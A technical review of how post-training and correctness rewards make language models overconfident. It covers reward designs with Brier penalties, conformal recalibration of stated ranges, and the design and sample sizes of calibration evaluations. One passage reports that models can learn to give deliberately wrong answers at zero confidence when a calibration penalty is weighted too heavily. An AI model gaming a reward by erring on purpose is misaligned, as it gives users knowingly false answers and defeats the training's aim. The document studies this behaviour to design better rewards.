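Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version trained further on example answers both used log loss, and both were better calibrated than the third, which was trained on preferences between pairs of answers. This suggests that changing the objective worsened calibration.

Other results suggest that more of the harm comes from training on example answers, called instruction tuning. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning significantly damaged calibration, while reinforcement learning from human feedback did little further damage. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), instruction-tuned versions of six models were on average 3.7% more accurate than the base versions, but their expected calibration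 error was 13.1% higher. Putting the questions in a chat format increased the error by another 2.7%.

Differences in tuning may explain the disagreement. Log loss encourages calibration only on text like the training text, and only while the model is still improving on new examples. Several passes over a small, unusual set of answers can make a model nearly certain of those answers without helping it elsewhere. The 2023 paper's results fit this explanation, since the damage to calibration grew with longer tuning and with poorly distributed synthetic data, and shrank when tuning changed only a small number of parameters.

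Increasing model size may make the problem worse. According to *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), the token probabilities of instruction-tuned models' answers often approach 100% as the models get larger.

After post-training, token probabilities may not be estimates of likelihood. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models a sentence about someone drawing a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. The chance of red is just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave the word "red" a probability of 99.7%. That is a terrible forecast, but it makes sense if the model is choosing which colour to write, because red is more likely. The 99.7% is the chance that the model will write "red", and the same model might correctly calculate the chance of drawing red if asked.

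### What a correctness reward leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. For maths and programming, the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If p is the chance that an answer is right and q is the confidence the model states, the expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence q, so a model scores the same whether it calls a guess "5% likely" or "certain". Guessing also has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know", which scores zero, whenever the chance p of being right is above zero. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks have the same flaw.

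This reward can also destroy calibration that a model already has. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has 40%. Log loss is lowest when the model assigns them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If it samples its answers from those probabilities, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Under the correctness reward, a model that answers A with probability r has an expected reward of 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.2r, which is highest when r is 1. Training therefore raises accuracy from 52% to 60% while pushing the probability of A from a calibrated 60% to an overconfident 100%.

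Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, observed this kind of change when they trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a correctness reward. On a set of competition problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the training improved its reasoning. (Their proof that such training must end with a single response goes too far. Any mixture of correct responses would earn the same reward.)

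### Making honest confidence pay

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier score from the correctness reward. A right answer now earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The expected reward has slope 2(p − q) with respect to the stated confidence q, where p is the chance that the answer is right. It therefore rises until q reaches p and falls after that, so the best confidence to state is p. If p is 60%, the expected reward is 0.36 for stating 60% but only 0.20 for stating 100%. When q equals p, the expected reward simplifies to p², which grows with p, so the best answer to give is still the one most likely to be right.

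The correctness reward has to be kept alongside the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, while an honest attempt at 60% confidence would have an expected penalty of 0.24. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that the combination is safe only if the Brier penalty has a weight of 1 or less. At a weight of 2, honest answers with less than a 50% chance of being right have a negative expected reward, so a deliberate error scores higher. The same is true of a log-loss penalty at any weight if the question is hard enough, because the penalty for confident errors has no limit. Tan and colleagues found that models can learn to make deliberate errors in practice, on selected questions, when the reward allows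 it.

### What happened when researchers trained models this way

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

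| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 |

On HotpotQA, the correctness reward reduced calibration error from 53 points to 37, entirely because the model was right more often. The trained model's accuracy and calibration error add up to exactly 100, as they would for a model that always states 100% confidence, and its AUROC of 0.50 is no better than chance. On the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse.

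With the Brier penalty, calibration error on HotpotQA fell to 3 points, while accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Similarly, after maths training, calibration error was 10 points with the penalty and 26 without it, while accuracy was 72.7% and 72.9%, respectively. The benefit only partly carried over to unfamiliar questions, where calibration error was still large, at 21 points.

The penalty reduced error more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty did. Adding that instruction to the model trained with only a correctness reward lowered its error on HotpotQA from 37 to 34. The model trained with the penalty had an error of only 9 even without the instruction.

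Ma and colleagues found that training for calibration reduced accuracy more. On competition maths, the Brier penalty and another combined method both lowered accuracy noticeably. They argue that the two goals conflict during training, because making right answers more probable also tends to make an overconfident model more confident. This doesn't contradict the proof by Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best possible result of training rather than the training process. Ma and colleagues instead train the reasoning only for correctness and the confidence statement only for calibration. Across five maths benchmarks, this matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning, beat the Brier method's accuracy by 4.3%, and reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128.

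In some attempts, the calibration reward hardly changed the model's stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a run with a Brier penalty on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Over 437 steps, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy on the training questions varied between 69% and 81%. Calibration error therefore depended on accuracy, ranging from 0.22 when accuracy was lowest to 0.12 when it was highest. The run was lightly tuned, and training the same model directly on examples of suitable confidence reduced its calibration error to 0.031.

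*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a likely cause. This kind of reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model produces. If the model almost never outputs 40%, training has almost no chance to reveal that 40% would receive a higher reward.

### Can models learn to recognise their own errors?

A good reward helps only if the model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what models use to do this. They trained ten small open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability the model would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

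The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Some of the gain may come from a change of format, because the trained models gave their prediction through an added output instead of writing a number. A high correlation also doesn't show that the models are calibrated, since predictions that are all 20 points too high can still correlate perfectly with accuracy.

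The predictions followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions they followed consistency, which is how strongly the model favours one option over the others, whether or not that option is right. If a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1. If the favoured option is wrong, the model's accuracy is only 0.01, and a prediction based on consistency will be wrong with high confidence.

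On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and they were far too high for many questions on which the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test problems resembled the training problems, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. But predictions from models trained on arithmetic followed consistency again when the researchers tested them on science or medicine.

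Models learned early in training to use consistency to judge how confident to be, and this worked on every subject. They learned to track their accuracy later, and this didn't carry over from one subject to another, as if they had memorised which kinds of question they were good at. Kadavath and colleagues saw something similar in 2022, when a model trained on trivia questions to predict whether it knew the answer was well calibrated on trivia but often poorly on other tasks.

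Consistency is still useful, and Yax and colleagues point out that it becomes a better guide to correctness as a model becomes more competent, because a competent model's consistent answers are usually right. Greater capability could therefore improve confidence estimates even if the model got no better at detecting errors it makes consistently. The experiment covered only small models that answered without reasoning, so larger reasoning models might do better.

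### From probabilities to written ranges

Most of this evidence concerns confidence in a single answer. The log-loss argument hardly applies to written ranges such as "2% to 4%". When a model learns from a text that contains a forecast range, log loss rewards it for predicting the numbers the author wrote, whether or not the range turned out to contain the truth, which may have come out years later in another document. A model that imitated human forecasters perfectly would therefore inherit their overconfidence. But imitation can't be the whole explanation, because some models' intervals contain the truth far less often than people's do.

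The argument does apply to the probabilities a model gives to the digits of a number. For a two-digit number, the probability of a value below 42 is the probability that the first digit is below 4, plus the probability that it is 4 multiplied by the probability that the second digit is then 0 or 1. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) uses this method to calculate the probability of any range and to train models on the CRPS of the resulting distribution. These internal probabilities can be better than the range the model writes, as they were for GPT-4o-mini on the rough-estimation questions of FermiEval. But post-training can damage them too, as seems to have happened with the Llama 3.1 models' epidemic forecasts.

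A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on the range a model writes or the confidence it states. If training improves a model's estimates without changing the width of its ranges, coverage (the share of ranges that contain the true value) should rise with capability. The comparison of small and large models on population statistics showed roughly this pattern. But this explanation doesn't account for Claude Sonnet 5's ranges, which seemed to narrow almost in proportion to its errors when it was given the treatments a clinical trial had tested. That could only happen if the width depends on the information the model has.

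Ranges could be based on how much a model's repeated answers differ, but they would be too narrow. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's test of repeated estimates, 89% of the variation in a typical model's errors was common to all its answers to the same question. If this is a share of the variance, the answers to one question differ from each other by only about a third as much as they differ from the truth (√0.11 = 0.33). If the errors followed a bell curve, a 90% interval based on the differences between answers would contain the truth only about 41% of the time. Wider sampling or longer reasoning would not reveal the shared error unless it led the model to different answers.

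Training could reward the ranges directly. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) does this for models that make predictions from tables of data, with a reward that combines coverage, width and the interval score. For language models, the interval score has an advantage over the Brier penalty, which a model can minimize by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting no confidence in it. The interval score prevents this because the model can't choose the true value of the quantity it is predicting. Under this reward, a model with better knowledge would score better by giving narrower ranges, while its coverage would ideally stay at the nominal level.

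## Which evaluation designs can tell the two effects apart?

An evaluator can separate better estimates from better calibration by giving models the same questions, then widening or narrowing each model's ranges until every model's ranges contain the true answer equally often. The size of the adjustment shows how badly calibrated a model was, and the width of its adjusted ranges shows how precise its estimates are. Published studies have usually reported only one of these two measurements.

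A design has to measure how much closer the estimates came to the truth, how much narrower the ranges became, and whether the widths now fit the errors better. McKenzie and colleagues used the midpoint of each range as the person's estimate, because earlier research had found that midpoints were close to people's best guesses. They warned that midpoints may be poor estimates near a natural limit such as zero. Midpoints are less reliable for language models, whose ranges can span several orders of magnitude. The midpoint of a range from 1 million to 100 million is 50.5 million, but the model's best guess may well be 10 million. Qin and Andriushchenko asked their models for a median as well as two bounds, but calculated errors from the midpoint.

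### How split conformal recalibration works

In split conformal prediction, the evaluator learns a correction from one set of questions with known answers, then applies it to other questions. Suppose a model has given 80% ranges for inflation in nine countries, each centred on its estimate.

1. For each country, we divide the model's error by half the width of its range. A result of 1 or less is a hit.
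2. We sort the nine results. Suppose they are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.5 and 4.0. Only four are hits, so coverage is 44%.
3. We take the eighth result, 2.5. Its position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of questions and 1 − α is the nominal level. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8.
4. We make every new range 2.5 times as wide. A range from 2% to 4% becomes one from 0.5% to 5.5%.

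The wider range for a tenth country contains the true value if that country's result is at most 2.5. If the tenth country is the same kind of case as the other nine, its result is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, and in eight of them it is at most 2.5. The range therefore has an 80% chance of containing the true value, however the errors are distributed.

Old and new questions that are alike in this sense are called exchangeable. If they are exchangeable, expected coverage is at least the nominal level and at most 1/(n + 1) above it, according to Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*. Expected coverage is an average over many possible calibration sets, and coverage varies from set to set. Its standard deviation is 12 percentage points with nine questions at the 80% level, and 1.3 points with 500 questions at the 90% level.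 A 95% range needs at least 19 calibration questions. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the largest result, and only an infinitely wide range keeps the guarantee.

### What remains at equal coverage

Suppose we recalibrate three models on the same inflation questions.

| Model | Average stated width | Correction | Average width afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 points | 2.5-fold | 10 points |
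| B | 2 points | 2.5-fold | 5 points |
| C | 4 points | 1.25-fold | 5 points |

Models A and B are equally overconfident, but B's ranges can be half as wide as A's for the same coverage. After recalibration, Model C's ranges are as informative as B's, and its original ranges were much better calibrated. Going from A to B is the case where coverage stays flat while errors and ranges shrink together.

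After recalibration, the average width of a model's intervals can fall because its estimates improved or because it became better at telling easy questions from hard ones. Either change makes its answers more useful. Evaluators should also report the interval score after recalibration, since average width alone can favor a forecaster who gives some ranges that are far too narrow.

*Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), an early example of this approach, tested nine open-source models or model series on five language tasks. It compared them on accuracy and on how many possible answers each had to keep to reach the required coverage.

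Sheng and colleagues studied models that grade written text. They used each model's token probabilities to predict an interval for the average score human raters would give, then compared the intervals' widths. For the fluency of summaries, one of their methods produced intervals that contained the average human score about 93% of the time for both GPT-4o mini and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The intervals averaged 1.44 points wide for GPT-4o mini and 1.31 for the DeepSeek model, so the DeepSeek model's probabilities contained more information about the human ratings. The two models were nearly equal on consistency and relevance. Because the models never stated ranges of their own, the comparison measures how informative their probabilities are but not their original calibration.

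### Two recalibrations of stated ranges

Epstein and colleagues recalibrated the ranges from FermiEval, their set of rough-estimation questions, using 500 questions to find the correction and another 500 to test it. They moved both ends of each range outwards by a fixed amount instead of stretching the range in proportion to its width. Coverage then came close to the nominal level for all three models. The table shows the models' interval scores, where lower is better.

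| Model | 90% level, before | 90% level, after | 99% level, before | 99% level, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 20.8 | 237.6 | 109.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.0 | 21.6 | 321.9 | 122.2 |
| Grok | 28.9 | 23.3 | 318.6 | 125.3 |

On average, recalibration improved the score by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at the 95% level and 59% at the 99% level. (The 54% in the paper's abstract matches GPT-4o-mini's improvement at the 99% level.)

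Recalibration also changed the ranking. At the 90% level, Grok scored better than Claude 3.5 Haiku before recalibration and worse afterwards. Grok therefore led at first because miscalibration hurt its score less, even though Haiku's answers contained more usable information. These differences are small, and the paper gives no standard errors for them. At the 99% level, the gap between Haiku and GPT-4o-mini shrank from 84 to 13, so most of it came from miscalibration.

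*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* used proportional corrections for its population statistics. For each combination of model, reasoning effort and dataset, it fitted the correction on 30% of the answers and tested it on the rest. Coverage, which had been between 9% and 44%, rose to near 95% in most cases.

The paper describes the corrections as making the ranges 2 to 5 times as wide, but its formula implies 4 to 10 times. The formula divides each error by the full width of the range, then multiplies that width by the correction to get the distance from the estimate to each end. If a range is 10 wide and the correction is 2, the new range extends 20 in each direction and is 40 wide. Widening by 4 to 10 times is broadly in line with the coverage formula, under which Claude Opus 4.5 would need ranges 3.5 times as wide and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 16 times. A correction for each model would show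 whether the larger ones were better calibrated, but the published figures of 2 to 5 don't show which model needed which correction.

The corrections are also imprecise. Each dataset had 100 questions, so each correction was based on at most about 30 answers. With 19 to 38 answers at the 95% level, the formula always picks the largest result, so one bad answer can set the width of every new range. The paper flags groups with fewer than 15 calibration answers, but even 15 to 18 are too few for a finite 95% range with the usual guarantee.

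### When the correction stops working

Recalibration can fail when the questions change. Koyun built recalibrated 90% intervals for a conventional statistical model trained on clinical trials. Their coverage was 90.6% on trials from the same period as the calibration data and 87.4% on later ones. When Koyun left out one area of medicine at a time and tested on it, coverage ranged from 77% to 95%.

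Recalibration can also fail when the questions stay the same but the model's settings change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They ran each model under 12 combinations of numerical precision, which operators often lower to save memory, and temperature, which makes the model's probabilities more or less extreme. For each question, the recalibrated model gives a list of options that should contain the right one 90% of the time.

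On the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, coverage under one fixed setting was 90.2% when the correction came from that same setting, but it averaged 63.9% with corrections from the other 11 settings and was 50.8% with the worst of them. On a test of common sense, the figures were 91.2%, 82.7% and 78.9%. Coverage barely fell for some combinations of model and dataset, and it was too high for a few, so the researchers could not rank the settings from safe to unsafe.

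For example, suppose a model gives two options probabilities of 90% and 10%. Halving the temperature changes these to 98.8% and 1.2%. A rule that keeps every option with a probability of at least 5% would then keep one option instead of two, even though the model has no new information.

Doula and Mühlhäuser restored coverage in nearly all cases by using the most cautious correction from any of the 12 settings, which made the lists longer. They tested lists of options, not written ranges, and never replaced one model with another. But if changing the temperature can invalidate a correction, evaluators shouldn't assume that one learned from an older model will suit its successor. Each model needs its own correction, learned at the settings its users will have.

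### An exchange test

Swapping the widths of two models' ranges can show how much of a difference in coverage comes from their estimates and how much from the widths. For each question, we put a range as wide as the weaker model's around the stronger model's estimate. We then count again how many ranges contain the true answer. This test is our own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose both models' errors follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 for the weaker model and 5 for the stronger one. The weaker model's 90% ranges imply a standard deviation of 5, and the stronger model's imply 4. The four combinations of errors and ranges have the following coverage.

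| | Weaker model's widths | Stronger model's widths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker model's estimates | 59% | 49% |
| Stronger model's estimates | 90% | 81% |

Coverage rises by 22 percentage points from the weaker model to the stronger one. Better estimates add 31 or 32 points and narrower ranges subtract 9 or 10, depending on which we change first. The stronger model is better calibrated, but only because its errors shrank more than its ranges did.

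The earlier estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 would have had about 36% coverage with Haiku's range widths was a rough version of this test, based on published averages. With the individual answers, an evaluator could count the hits without assuming a bell curve. Koyun has released every model's individual outputs, so anyone could run the test on the clinical trial predictions. If an estimate isn't in the middle of its range, the evaluator should exchange the distances to the two ends separately. For answers that range from fractions to billions, the evaluator should exchange widths on a logarithmic scale. Otherwise, the width of a weak model's range around 10 million could be absurdly large for a better estimate of 10,000.

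One important flaw of the exchange is that it breaks any link between a model's widths and its own errors. We can measure that link by shuffling a model's widths among its own questions. The earlier model that could tell easy questions from hard ones had error standard deviations of 4 and 8, with correct 90% ranges for both. Shuffling would lower its coverage from 90% to 85% and worsen its expected interval score from 24.8 to 31.5. If shuffling a model's widths changed nothing, the widths would hold no information about which of its answers to distrust.

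### Levels, difficulty and tails

Testing a model's ranges at several nominal levels shows whether one correction is enough. If errors follow a bell curve and the ranges are too narrow by a constant factor, the same correction will work at 80%, 90% and 95%. A correction that grows with the level suggests that the model leaves out the tails, or that its errors have heavier tails than a bell curve.

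Interval scores at different levels aren't directly comparable, however, because the penalty for each unit by which a range misses the outcome is 10 at the 80% level and 40 at the 95% level. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with normally distributed errors would have a score a third higher at 95% than at 80%. Qin and Andriushchenko report that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had better scores at higher levels, while Gemini 3 Pro had worse ones. That pattern can't by itself show which model adjusted its ranges best.

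To compare coverage on easy and hard questions, an evaluator should group the questions in advance and use the same groups for every model. The number of searches a model makes is a poor basis for grouping, because the groups would then differ from model to model. Simulated worlds provide a better basis, because the replays by Lee and colleagues show how unpredictable each question was for any forecaster.

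Replays also remove luck from the score. Lee and colleagues subtract the score that the true distribution of outcomes would have earned, so a perfect forecast gets zero. They then compared these overall scores with how closely each model's probabilities followed the true ones. In FreeCiv, on events with a true probability between 5% and 95%, capability correlated strongly with following the true probabilities closely (0.72) but only weakly with better overall scores (0.18). All 24 models' forecasts were too low on average, which probably hid much of the improvement in overall scores. The researchers had chosen the questions to spread the true probabilities evenly, so this bias may be larger or smaller on an ordinary set of questions. In a simulation based on the city-building game SimCity, both correlations were close to 0.8.

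Rare events need separate evaluation because, as Merrill and colleagues found, the ranking of models can reverse when a score includes the tails. The SimCity test included 940 events with true probabilities of up to 5% and an average of 1.5%, so only about 14 would happen in a typical single history. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 replays to estimate each probability. They found that every model's forecasts for these events were too high, averaging between 5% and 30%, but that more capable models overestimated by less.

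Low coverage can come from misplaced estimates or from narrow ranges, and Lee and colleagues caution that even replays don't show which. Comparing the widths of ranges that caught the true value with those that missed it doesn't separate the two causes either, because harder questions produce both wider ranges and more misses. *CausalDS* therefore measured how much wider each missed range needed to be.

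### Comparing sizes and generations

Models from the same family usually share more of their training data and methods than models from different companies, so comparing several sizes within a family shows the effect of size more clearly. Open-weight families such as Llama and Qwen are best for this because their sizes are public. Post-training can still affect small and large models differently, so the comparison should include versions from before and after post-training where possible.

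Models cannot recall the answers to questions resolved after training, but each set of questions soon goes out of date. Qin and Andriushchenko's questions had all resolved by January 2026, so a model trained on later text may have learned the answers. To compare generations, evaluators have to give old and new models fresh questions. The newer model may then have an advantage because its training data end closer to the events. Giving both models the same recent news articles reduces this advantage.

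Removing questions that a model could have memorised can leave too few for a clear result. In Koyun's data, 217 comparisons from 152 trials were safely after Llama 3.1 70B's training cutoff. Telling the model which treatments the trial tested reduced its squared error by 1% on these comparisons, compared with 10% on the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 24 percentage points lower on the later comparisons to 6 points higher, so memorisation may or may not explain the difference.

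### When a model doesn't answer

A model that skips hard questions can look more accurate than it is. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* reports an extreme case, DeepSeek-Reasoner, which answered the same 400 questions at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | No valid answer | Median error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 88.8% | 5.9% |
| Medium | 14.5% | 25.7% |
| High | 0% | 24.2% |

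The model's error was four times as large with more reasoning, probably at least partly because it answered a different set of questions. At low effort it answered only about 45, which were probably easier. On most of the others it used up its 2,000-token allowance before answering, rather than choosing to decline. The effect is smaller for Gemini 3 Pro, whose median error was 15.9% when it left out 21.5% of the questions and 20.9% when it answered all of them.

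Evaluators can avoid this by comparing models only on questions that both answered, or by filling each gap with a standard forecast, such as a range based on the other answers in the dataset. They can also check whether the missing answers could change the conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no valid answer to about 25% of the questions. If all the missing ranges had contained the correct answer, its coverage would have been 32% instead of 9.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 left out fewer than 2%, and its coverage would still have been about 42% if all of those ranges had missed. Opus therefore had higher coverage whatever the missing answers would have been. Missing answers could change the conclusion for GPT-5.2 and its smaller relatives, where the gap was smaller (20.0% against 14.8%).

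### How many questions are enough?

Coverage needs many questions because each one gives only a hit or a miss. Suppose we want to detect a rise from 60% to 65% with 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding the rise if it is real, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each model answers its own independent questions, the number per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470.

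The first term comes from the chosen error rates, the second is the sum of each model's variance on a single question scored as a hit or miss, and the last is the square of the difference we want to detect. Halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of questions needed.

Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the number of questions needed. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends calculating the difference between the two models' scores on each question and then averaging the differences. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong cancel out, which removes much of the noise from differences in difficulty. The size of the reduction depends on how strongly the two models' correct answers correlate.

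| Correlation between the models' hits | Only the stronger model hits | Only the weaker model hits | Questions needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 26% | 21% | 1,470 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 15% | 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 9% | 730 |
| 0.75 | 8% | 3% | 370 |

*evalci* (2026) presents software for such calculations that lets users set how strongly shared difficulty links two models' results. It also corrects for testing many pairs of models at once. Qin and Andriushchenko's eleven models form 55 pairs, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce nearly three apparent differences on average, even if all the models had the same true coverage.

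These numbers assume independent questions. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Making up for that would take nine times as many questions. Forecasting questions about the same election or oil shock are similarly related. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

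Repeating questions is a poor substitute for adding new ones. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, answering each question twice reduces the variance of the estimate by a third, and further repeats can't bring the total reduction above two-thirds. Repeats help even less if a model makes nearly the same error every time.

A small study can easily miss a real change, so a claim that coverage stayed flat needs its own test. The evaluator should decide in advance how large a change counts as negligible, say 5 percentage points either way, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. If true coverage is 60% for both models, an 80% chance of ruling out a larger change requires about 1,640 questions per model, or 820 shared questions if the two models' hits have a correlation of 0.5.

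By this standard, the clinical trials are reasonable evidence of flat coverage. Claude Sonnet 5's coverage rose by roughly 1 point when it was told which treatments a trial had tested. If its hits with and without that information have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for 878 comparisons would be about 1.5 points, or somewhat more because some comparisons come from the same trial. A change of more than 5 points is therefore unlikely. Detecting the 0.7-point difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 would take about 60,000 independent questions per model.

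### The designs compared

| Design | What it identifies | What it leaves confounded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage at one level | Whether ranges contain the truth as often as stated, on average | Better estimates, wider ranges and easier questions |
| Interval score or CRPS alone | Overall quality of the forecasts | Better estimates and better calibration |
| Coverage, width and point error on the same questions | How each of the three changed | Whether widths follow errors from question to question |
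| Recalibration to equal coverage | Original miscalibration, from the correction, and usable information, from the remaining width | Better estimates and better recognition of hard questions |
| Exchange of widths between models | How much of a coverage change comes from estimates and how much from widths | Any link between a model's widths and its own errors |
| Shuffling one model's widths | Whether its widths follow its errors | Whether the model recognises its own errors or only which topics are hard |
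| Several nominal levels | Whether one correction fits all levels | Missing tails in the ranges and heavy tails in the errors |
| Coverage by difficulty | Overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel on average | Misplaced estimates and narrow ranges within each group |
| Several sizes from one family | The effect of size under similar training | Whether size improved the estimates or the ranges |
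| Questions resolved after training | Performance without memorised answers | Forecasting skill and more recent knowledge |
| Replayed simulations | Forecast quality without luck in the outcomes | General forecasting skill and familiarity with the simulation |
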